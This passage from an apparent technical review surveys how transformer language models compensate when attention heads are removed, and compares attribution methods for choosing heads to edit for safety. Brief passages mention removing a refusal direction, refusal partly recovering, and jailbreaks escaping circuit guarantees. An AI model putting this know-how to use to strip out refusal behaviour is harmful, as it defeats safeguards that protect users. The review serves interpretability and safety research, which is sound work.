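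A good deal of evidence also counts against iterative inference, some of it from the same paper. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that the model does not compensate for heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token. Some behaviours need several steps in a fixed order, and a later layer can't easily redo a missing early step.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time, mostly on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, although the second-half layers were important for the final prediction. This is more consistent with late layers refining an answer than with their correcting one another, because a layer that reduces the remaining error should change its output when an earlier correction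 is missing. The measure could still miss a small change that strongly affects one particular logit.

Early predictions also change more than the word "refinement" suggests. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read off the most likely next token after each layer. When the top prediction after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common tokens, the final prediction was different almost 80 percent of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the model narrowed the candidates to the valid options and the second half chose among them, which looks more like a division of labour than refinement.

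*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) still lists self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. That is reasonable, but the same observation can't also confirm that iterative inference causes self-repair.

### From finding heads to controlling behaviour

Some errors are acceptable in circuit discovery but not in safety work. Suppose two heads have direct effects of 2 and 1.5 logits, and the model compensates for 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. Removing them lowers the output by 0.4 and 1.2 logits, respectively. Both effects are far above a typical head's 0.02, so a researcher would rightly include both heads in the circuit. But an engineer who removed the higher-scoring head first would get only a third of the effect of removing the other.

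Measuring the total effect of each edit would catch that mistake. Variation between prompts is harder to handle. Where the model overcorrects, an edit moves the output in the wrong direction, and a stronger edit could make this worse. The Llama-3 pruning study took medians across groups of examples because disabling a head occasionally caused a large jump in error on a few of them. This is sensible for deciding which heads to prune, but those few examples might be the ones that matter in safety work.

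uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested how badly published circuits do on their worst inputs. They kept each circuit intact, replaced everything else in the model with its values on other prompts, and compared the output with the full model's. Their measure of the difference is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. For the Mary-and-John circuit it averaged 5.15 over a million pairs of prompts and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", perhaps because parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for completing a range of years did much better, and its top answer matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases. These tests ask whether a circuit explains a model, so they are only indirect evidence about edits. But the necklace prompts were ordinary sentences from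 the original task, and nobody had written them to cause trouble.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many random test prompts it takes to put an upper limit on rare errors. About 1,050 are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 31,000. Engineers could run that many, but the guarantee covers only prompts drawn at random from the same source, and attackers don't choose prompts at random.

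Two newer methods offer stronger guarantees for circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides them at the level of the dataset used to find a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit stays close to the full model throughout a continuous region around chosen inputs. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request would probably fall outside any such region. A guarantee about a circuit in the unedited model also doesn't automatically cover the edited model.

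Rushing and Nanda also studied compensation only for direct effects, a limitation they list and one that matters for refusal. Their results give no estimate of how much a model would compensate for losing a head that acts only on the words of a dangerous request, before the reply begins.

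## The case that later layers were already opposing the head

Both positions so far treat compensation as a response to the edit. On a third view, some later components already counteract a head before the edit, and removing the head leaves them with less to counteract. The output falls by less than the head's direct effect, as it would if a backup had taken over, but no component has started doing anything new.

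This would also help explain why training produces compensation in models that never lose a layer. A component that opposes a head may be useful on ordinary text, and compensation would then be a side effect.

### A head that suppresses repetition

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. L10H7 is also one of the two negative name movers from the Mary-and-John task. It lowers the right answer's logit there because the right answer is a copied word, but it improves the model's predictions across ordinary text.

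McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by keeping only its attention to words the model was already predicting, and only the part of its output that lowers those words' logits. The reduced head kept 76.9 percent of the original's effect on the model's predictions. The head also seems to reduce the model's confidence, since removing its direct effect alone turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident.

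On the Mary-and-John task, the name movers raise "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers it. Without the name movers' signal, L10H7 attends about equally to both names, so it no longer lowers the right one in particular. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation.

Backup heads, by contrast, compensate without having opposed the answer beforehand. The name movers' output normally makes a backup head attend less to the name it would otherwise copy. When the name movers are removed, the backup head attends to that name more and copies it.

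### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing opposition explains compensation much more generally. They gave chat versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) short factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

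They then set the core to a range of doses, from its normal value (+1) through the midpoint (0) to its value on the partner statement (−1) and beyond.

At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's value with the one it takes on the partner statement, with that statement's core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the unit's contribution, E. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Their proposed law is

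E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is the dose and "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is at the midpoint. The slope, γ, is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. We call a unit with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope a counterweight.

The numbers below are invented, for a counterweight with own = 0.4 and γ = −0.6.

| Dose | Value of the core | Unit's contribution |
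|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| 0 | midpoint | 0.4 |
| −1 | value on the partner statement | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

According to the law, the core had already been lowering the unit's contribution by 0.6, and moving the core to the midpoint removed that reduction. This changed the unit from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, which someone who compared only the first two rows might mistake for backup behavior.

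Intermediate doses can distinguish the two explanations. A backup that switches on when a signal disappears should stay near −0.2 until the dose passes a threshold, then rise, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the dose, reaching 0.1 at a dose of +½. An ordinary ablation experiment can't show the difference because it compares the unedited model with only one other state.

### How well the law holds

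Ahmad and colleagues chose units to test from the models' weights, looking for ones that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then ran the model at +½ and −½. The share of variance the lines explained at the new doses ranged from 65 percent in Mistral to 91 percent in Llama.

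For example, the strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5 has a fitted contribution of about −2.95 logits at the normal dose, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 at full reversal, so it opposes the right verdict throughout. In an experiment that moved the core to the midpoint, its weaker opposition would still count as 1.16 logits of compensation. The anti-erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda found also fit this description.

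The weights partly predict which units will respond. A later unit's slope tends to be steeper when the core's output aligns more closely with the weights that unit applies to the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, this method can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The main counterweights were also present in the versions of the models without chat training, so pretraining must have produced them.

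The law may also explain why compensation varies so much between prompts. If a researcher resamples the core's value from a balanced set of true and false statements, about half the replacements come from a statement of the same kind and change little, while the rest nearly reverse the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but when a pair's two values are close together, a small change becomes a large dose, which in one case reached a magnitude of 5.1. Measured compensation would therefore look erratic even if every slope were fixed.

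These results all come from one true/false task, measured at one token. Forty-nine of the 68 units are single neurons, and the rest are parts of heads or MLP layers. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about later layers in general. Most of a counterweight's opposition also comes from sources other than the core, which accounted for only 39 percent of a typical unit's contribution in the unedited model.

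The test of the fitted lines is also weaker than it sounds, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the fitted lines did. The results support a smooth response over a sudden switch, but they don't show that the response is linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flatten, and only ten of the 68 units still followed their fitted lines.

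Ahmad and colleagues' limit of 4.5 percent on normalisation's share comes from only three neurons, each in a different model. The limit also applies to swaps, which can preserve or even increase the length of the residual stream, so it doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's higher estimate for removed heads.

### Counterweights or backups?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whole heads, using the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They treated two of the name movers as the core and made pairs of prompts by swapping the names. Seven of the ten later heads from the known circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, while the steepest among the backup name movers was −0.127. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup effect is the release of a connection that was already active.

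For L10H7 this is convincing, since McDougall and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by a different method. It fits the backup heads less naturally. A negative slope means that the core's signal lowers a head's contribution, but the head may still support the right answer at every dose. For example, a head with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.1 would contribute 0.4 normally and 0.5 with the core at the midpoint, so it would count as a counterweight even though it never opposed the answer.

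The backup heads seem to be of this kind. McDougall and colleagues found that they did little to oppose the right name in the unedited model, and began adding to that name's lead once the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues describe such heads as weak components that become important once the main circuit is missing. Both descriptions fit the data, and the dispute is partly about what to call a head that another head was suppressing.

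A more substantial disagreement is whether some components do nothing until a signal disappears. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a component would be a genuine backup and that their results don't rule it out. A backup would be a much bigger problem for an engineer than a counterweight. The engineer could measure how strongly a counterweight responds by making small changes to the head, but those changes would reveal nothing about a backup that responds only past a threshold.

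Gupta and colleagues measured suppression and backup separately. Removing ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Heads that suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and the net change in all other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51. The suppressing heads had lowered the margin by only 0.41 logits before the removal, so reducing their suppression further could have added little more. When twenty or more heads were removed, the other components contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads.

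The balance also depends on model size. In the experiment below, Gupta and colleagues removed name-copying heads and then held fixed the output of either the main backup heads or both the backup and the suppressing heads. All figures are in logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drop in margin, all components free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
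| Drop with backup heads frozen | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Drop with backup and suppressing heads frozen | 0.73 | 1.02 |

Freezing the suppressing heads as well as the backups caused a further loss of 0.65 logits in the small model but only 0.14 in the large one. The small model normally applies about 1.1 logits of suppression on this task, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so it has far more suppression to release.

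Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small models need suppression to correct an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead peaked partway through the network and then fell, whereas in the two largest it was highest at the end. Suppression and overshoot also tended to grow together during training, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

Copy suppression therefore can't explain most of the compensation in the 12B model, but standing opposition in general still might. The two suppressing heads in the experiment are the ones that most clearly passed a test for copy suppression. Nobody has classified the other components, and some could be counterweights like the neurons in the true/false study.

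### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Whole layers also oppose one another in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the cosine between the two additions averaged about −0.2. If both additions had the same length, the second layer would cancel a fifth of what the first added. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

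Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output before passing it to the next. The opposition grew almost in proportion as they increased the output from zero to twice its normal size. When they removed the output, some early layers wrote in the missing direction instead of against it. They propose, but did not test, that each layer writes candidate features and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For the "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete the first two.

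Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested whether a layer opposes specific content in the previous layer's output. They replaced that output with a random vector of the same length and ran the next layer again. If the opposition depended on content, it should have been much weaker for the random vector. But in the six models where neighbouring layers clearly cancelled, the next layer opposed the real output only 1.17 to 1.26 times as strongly as the random vector. Opposition to any random direction accounted for 55 to 70 percent of the cancellation.

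Most of the remainder also appeared with random vectors that resembled the previous layer's usual output. At most 12 percent depended on that layer's actual output at that token. The next MLP also opposed the parts of each layer's output that worsened the model's prediction and the parts that improved it almost equally, which is hard to reconcile with selective rejection.

The opposition appears to come mainly from the gated MLP layers in most recent models. Each neuron in these layers multiplies a signal from the residual stream by a gate. With the usual gate functions, a closed gate is slightly negative rather than zero, reaching −0.28 at the lowest for the most common function. A neuron with a closed gate therefore passes on a small negative copy of its input. For example, if the gate is at −0.1 and the input is 2, the neuron contributes −0.2. If it writes in the same direction as it reads,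 it cancels a little of what was there. A single neuron has little effect, but between 62 and 83 percent of gates are closed at a typical token.

Setting the closed gates in one MLP to exactly zero moved the average cosine from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained both models further while gradually removing the leak, the cancellation disappeared, although the models became worse at predicting text. The cancellation remained in Qwen comparison models that lost as much accuracy but kept the leak.

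The evidence is less clear in models where neighbouring layers cancel only weakly. In three of these models, random directions accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the cancellation, which met the threshold Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for rejecting their claim. The leak also can't explain the best-known examples of compensation, because GPT-2 has no gated MLPs and copy suppression happens in attention heads.

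Models also absorb changes in some directions more than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made small changes to the residual stream and found that models largely absorbed them. The models absorbed less of a change along the difference between two contrasting prompts than of a change that mixed two such differences. An edit along a direction the model uses may therefore be absorbed less than an edit along an arbitrary one.

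### Planning an edit around the opposition

An engineer can plan for a fixed counterweight. Suppose a head directly adds 1 logit for each unit of dose and its counterweights have a combined slope of −0.4. Each unit of dose then moves the output by 0.6 logits, so the direct change must be two-thirds larger than the desired change in output. Counterweights can also change which head is the better target. A second head with a direct effect of 0.8 and a combined slope of −0.1 would move the output by 0.7 logits, more than the first, despite its lower attribution score.

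Whether this works for strengthening a head is much less clear, because Ahmad and colleagues tested doses only from +1 down to −7, and making a refusal head stronger than normal would require a dose above +1. If the linear trend continued, the counterweight in the invented example would go from −0.2 at a dose of +1 to −0.8 at +2, so its opposition would grow with the edit. In the layer-scaling experiment, opposition also grew up to double strength. Beyond that, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer's capacity to oppose began to diminish, and they suggest this may be why steering often needs very large changes. A steering test by Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not settle the question.

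The dose is also hard to know once a model is in use. The experiments matched every statement with a partner, but a user's request has none, and the same edit can be a small dose on one prompt and a large dose on another. In models with two core neurons, small changes to both together moved the later units more than the sum of their separate effects, so an engineer who edits ten heads would have to measure them as a group.

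No study here measured counterweights to refusal. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that standing counterweights are responsible when refusal partly recovers after someone deletes the refusal direction, but offer no evidence. Finding such counterweights would require pairs of harmful and harmless requests and a range of doses, preferably including some above +1.

Generic damping would weaken any edit, however the engineer chose the head, so better attribution wouldn't help. The obvious remedy is a stronger edit. But damping that treats all directions alike should do little to change the ranking of heads within a layer, and it would also weaken an attacker's edits.

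Later layers could cancel a considerable part of an edit. In Llama-3.2-1B, the next MLP responded to a layer's output by writing about half as much in the opposite direction. MLPs also opposed output from two layers earlier, 90 to 95 percent as strongly as output from the layer just before. The losses could therefore build up over several layers and be largest for edits to early heads. If each layer removed a fifth of an edit and nothing restored it, about a third would be left after five layers.

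## Whether attribution on the unedited model finds the right heads

An attribution score describes a head in an unedited model. Whether it identifies the right head to edit depends on which effect it estimates, because compensation lowers some scores and does not affect others. The most serious failures involve heads that can substitute for one another, since a method that tests them one at a time may score all of them near zero.

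### What each score estimates

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer's logit. Compensation can't distort this score, since nothing is removed, but the score also doesn't show whether later components would compensate if the head were removed.

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a second prompt and reruns the later layers. It is resample ablation with a carefully chosen prompt, so it measures the head's total effect after any compensation by later layers.

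Path patching changes what one head passes to one chosen later component and keeps the original values on all other routes. If that component is the output, the result is the head's direct effect; if it is a later head, the result is the part of the effect that travels through that head. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the Mary-and-John circuit. The method is good for working out how a signal travels, but it can't predict the outcome of an edit because it leaves out responses on every other route.

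Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching scores all of them with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how fast the output changes as each internal value changes. If h is a head's output on the original prompt and h′ its output on the second prompt, then

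estimated change = (h′ − h) · ∂Y/∂h.

Attribution extrapolates linearly from the unedited model. Its gradient passes through the later layers and includes their first-order response to the edit, so the formula estimates the total effect.

| Method | Effect it estimates | Influence of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Direct effect | None, so compensated heads still score highly |
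| Activation patching | Total effect | Lowers the score of a compensated head |
| Path patching | Effect along a chosen route | Only responses on that route count |
| Attribution patching | Total effect, extrapolated | Lowers the score and adds estimation error |

### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose heads A and B each send a signal to a later layer, which produces the answer if it receives at least one of them. Let a be 1 when head A is present and 0 when it is removed, and define b in the same way. The output is then

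Y = a + b − ab.

| Heads removed | Output | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

Activation patching gives both heads a score of 0, although removing both makes the behaviour disappear. Attribution patching also gives 0, because the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 as long as B is present. Direct logit attribution gives 0 as well, because neither head writes directly to the output.

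Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compare this kind of case to Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. If only one soldier is stopped, the prisoner still dies, so testing the soldiers one at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

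The reverse test, which restores heads instead of removing them, does find the two heads. If both are removed first, restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. But the reverse test fails when the behaviour needs both heads, so that Y = ab. Restoring only one head then leaves the output at 0, even though removing either one from the intact model lowers the output by 1.

### Interaction effects in patching scores

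Researchers call the first direction noising and the second denoising. Noising runs the model on the original prompt and inserts a head's output from the second prompt. Denoising runs the second prompt and inserts the head's original output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two scores differ by an interaction term:

noising score = denoising score + interaction.

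The interaction is the output on the original prompt, minus the outputs of the two patched runs, plus the output on the second prompt. In the either-or example this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which turns a denoising score of 1 into a noising score of 0. When both heads are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which turns a denoising score of 0 into a noising score of 1. An engineer needs the noising score to forecast what an edit will do, because it measures the edit's total effect on the working model. The interaction shows how much of that effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

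On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, one name mover had the highest denoising score of all 144 heads, at 2.58 logits. Its interaction of −2.28 reduced its noising score to 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Four backup heads that closely resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. By contrast, nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. The second prompt had three different names, so these heads had no repetition to detect.

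The second prompt affects how much the two rankings disagree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.92. With three unrelated names it was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium only 0.15. The interaction tends to grow as a head's outputs on the two prompts become more different. But closely matched prompts aren't necessarily better, because they can leave the repetition in place, which hides the heads that respond to it. One head that noising ranked second with unrelated names fell out of the top 26 with swapped names.

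A negative interaction suggests that something else can compensate for a head, but doesn't identify what. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup had an interaction close to zero, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the name movers were removed. Only a test that removes the name movers can distinguish these cases.

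Interactions between whole groups of heads can be larger still. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the margin between the names by 4.75 logits, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit normally add 1.44 logits to the right name's lead, but without the circuit they shift the margin by 1.08 logits towards the wrong name. Scoring those heads in the intact model would therefore give the wrong sign for their combined effect in a model that had lost the circuit.

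In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much single-head patching can miss in an idealised case where the output is a cubic function of two heads' outputs and the first head affects the second linearly. The function has ten coefficients, but patching one head at a time can determine only seven combinations of them. With five heads, it can determine only 16 combinations of the 56 coefficients. The connections in real models are not exactly linear, and Kadu and colleagues found no such interaction that was completely undetectable, although single-head tests often constrained the relevant interactions weakly.

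They also directly measured an interaction between two heads in GPT-2 small. They changed an earlier head in the Mary-and-John circuit, set a name mover's output to chosen values, and checked whether the name mover's effect stayed the same. It typically changed by only 2.6 percent, though the largest change in a typical run was 17 percent. So the two effects nearly add up when the experimenter fixes both outputs, but they need not in an ordinary edit, where changing the earlier head can also change the name mover's output. The effect of overriding several heads' outputs may therefore be easier to predict than the effect of rescaling them, since a rescaled head's output still depends on upstream changes.

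### Errors in the gradient approximation

All of this applies to exact patching, and attribution patching adds errors of its own, which can be large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared it with activation patching on the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation. The exact results explained only 27 percent of the variance in the estimates. But averaged over three tasks, the estimates recovered published circuits better than an automated search that used exact patches, so attribution patching can evidently be useful for making a shortlist even when it measures effects poorly.

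Compensation causes one of the errors. Suppose removing a head directly lowers the logit by 1 and later layers restore 0.9, for a total effect of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates that recovery by 10 percent, at 0.99, the estimated total effect is −0.01, a tenth of its true size. Kramár and colleagues call this cancellation, and it is worst for heads whose removal the model almost fully compensates for.

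The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When that layer is the one responsible for the compensation, the two effects no longer cancel. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides the sum by the number of layers minus one.

For example, suppose the model has 24 layers and only one compensates for the head. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.01. The sum is 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives 0.053. That is about half of the true 0.1, but it is five times the uncorrected estimate and might be enough to put the head on a shortlist.

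In Pythia-12B, GradDrop identified three neurons whose importance ordinary attribution patching had badly underestimated on a question about which country a city is in. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so the cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to affect different components on different prompts.

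GradDrop was designed to approximate activation patching, and it can't be relied on to find a head that activation patching would miss. In the either-or example, the gradient is already zero where the two signals meet, and blocking another layer leaves it at zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the later layers' response. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. With g for the gradient, δ for h′ − h and H for the matrix of second derivatives,

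corrected change = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The size of the second term relative to the first also serves as a reliability score, where higher means less reliable. If the first term is −0.5 and the second is +0.3, the score is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is −0.2. An engineer can calculate this without running the patch, then spend extra computing time only on the heads with high scores. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, though most of the components it flagged did not have errors that large.

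The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The five-step version splits the change into smaller pieces and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
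| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on names in two of the models and barely helps on facts. In Pythia-410M, the change is too big for a single step, so the correction overshoots and doubles the error.

Even a perfect correction would leave the either-or heads with attribution scores of zero. With b fixed, Y = a + b − ab is linear in a, so its second derivative is zero and there is nothing to correct. The missing effect is entirely in the −ab term, which involves both heads. Zhang and Wang omit such cross terms because there are too many to measure. A model with 1,024 heads has over 500,000 pairs.

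### Compensation inside the attention softmax

Compensation can also occur inside a single head. A head computes a raw score for each earlier token, and a softmax converts these scores into attention weights that sum to 1, so lowering one score raises the other weights. In an example from Edin and colleagues, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first token's score moves all the weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing the first two tokens' scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0.

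The gradient disappears too. Write s for the attention weights and g for how strongly each weight affects the answer. The gradient for the raw score of token j is

sⱼ × the sum over other tokens k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Here g is 1, 1 and 0. The first two tokens have equal values of g, so their term vanishes, and the third has a weight of zero. The error also affects any earlier head that helped set those scores, because the gradient must pass through the softmax to reach that head.

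Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which flattens the attention weights during the backward pass only. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first token would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08 instead of 0. GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input.

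GIM had the best results on a benchmark for finding circuits, but Zhang and Wang found it worse than ordinary attribution patching at estimating single-head effects on 12 of 13 tasks. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, its error was 55 percent, compared with 18 percent for attribution patching. These results are compatible because GIM is designed to approximate the effect of removing several interacting parts together, which should differ from the effect of removing one when any of them is enough on its own. An engineer could reasonably use GIM to look for candidate heads, but not to predict what happens when one head changes.

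### Conditional co-ablation

GIM makes a general allowance for interactions without knowing which heads the engineer will edit. Conditional co-ablation, developed by Gong and colleagues, starts from a chosen set of heads, S, and looks for others that become more important once S is gone. It removes each remaining head twice, first from the unedited model and then from the model without S. The score is

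score = E(effect of removing the head after S) − E(effect of removing the head alone).

E measures the size of a change across all the logits. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is that token's probability in the unedited model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

E = sum over tokens of pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift shared by all tokens, which wouldn't affect the model's predictions. The formula doesn't need to know the right answer.

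The subtraction separates backups from heads that always matter. Suppose one head's E stays at 0.50 when S is removed, while another's rises from 0.01 to 0.09. The first head has a larger effect throughout, but it scores 0 and the second scores 0.08.

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head, using a version of the either-or case. A is the main head, B is its backup, and the output is again a + b − ab. A third head, N, is as active as B but has no influence on the output. While A is present, B and N have the same activation, the same gradient of 0 and the same ablation effect of 0, so any score calculated from those three quantities is the same for both. After A is removed, removing B lowers the output by 1, while removing N still has no effect.

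The main test used the three name movers in GPT-2 small as S and checked how highly each method ranked the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. Each AUC below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | Unedited | 0.603 |
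| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Unedited | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | Edited | 0.758 |
| Tendency to be active together with the name movers | Unedited | 0.93 |
| Change in the GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since taking the same difference with GradDrop works almost as well. The fourth row also shows a practical limit of the proof, which covers information about each head separately. Real backups are not perfectly dormant, and comparing their activity with the name movers' activity was nearly enough to find them without removing anything.

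An AUC of 0.941 is also less impressive than it sounds, because only eight of the 141 heads count as correct. The eight highest-ranked heads included four of the documented backups, and the top twenty included six. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the labels, because several of the documented backups do not become more important when the name movers are removed.

Removing any three heads disturbs the model, so Gong and colleagues checked whether the disturbance alone could explain the result. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using these sets as S gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than guessing, so the method's result depends on which heads are removed.

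The evidence that the selected heads serve the same function as the backups is more mixed. With the name movers removed, holding the top eight at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. But removing them along with the name movers did not closely reproduce the effect of removing the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 logits on average, only a little less than the 1.24 for random heads.

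Results beyond GPT-2 are even weaker. In eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, together with ten more heads chosen by each method. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ten random heads in every model. Averaged across model families, the combined damage was 6.7 times as large, or about 3.6 times without one extreme result from Qwen2.5-7B. But GradDrop, which uses only the unedited model, averaged 6.9 times. Nobody has documented the backups in these models, so the test also can't distinguish backups from heads that were already important for the task.

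In a separate test with four kinds of starting set, the scores agreed with directly measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation seems good for choosing which heads to test further, but not for replacing those tests.

### Choosing a score for a planned edit

Direct effects are enough to shortlist late heads that write the answer themselves. They take little compute to calculate, and compensation doesn't push the main heads down the list. They are also enough to check whether an edit changed a head's own contribution as intended. To predict the model's behaviour, engineers need to measure the total effect of the exact edit they plan to make.

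An edit to several heads needs a joint test. The engineer only has to test the group that will be edited, even though ten heads can form 1,013 groups of two or more. Joint testing matters most when the goal is to delete a behaviour, because a single missed backup head can restore it. After testing the planned edit, the engineer can use conditional co-ablation to look for backups, add the confirmed ones to the edit, and scan again. A full scan of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

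The scan's accuracy depends on its starting set of heads, which Gong and colleagues assume the analyst already has. In GPT-2 small, leaving heads out of this set did little harm, since a single name mover was enough to reach an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads did more harm, with one lowering the AUC to 0.92 and four lowering it to 0.74. For a less familiar behaviour such as refusal, the starting set would have to come from another attribution method and would include that method's errors.

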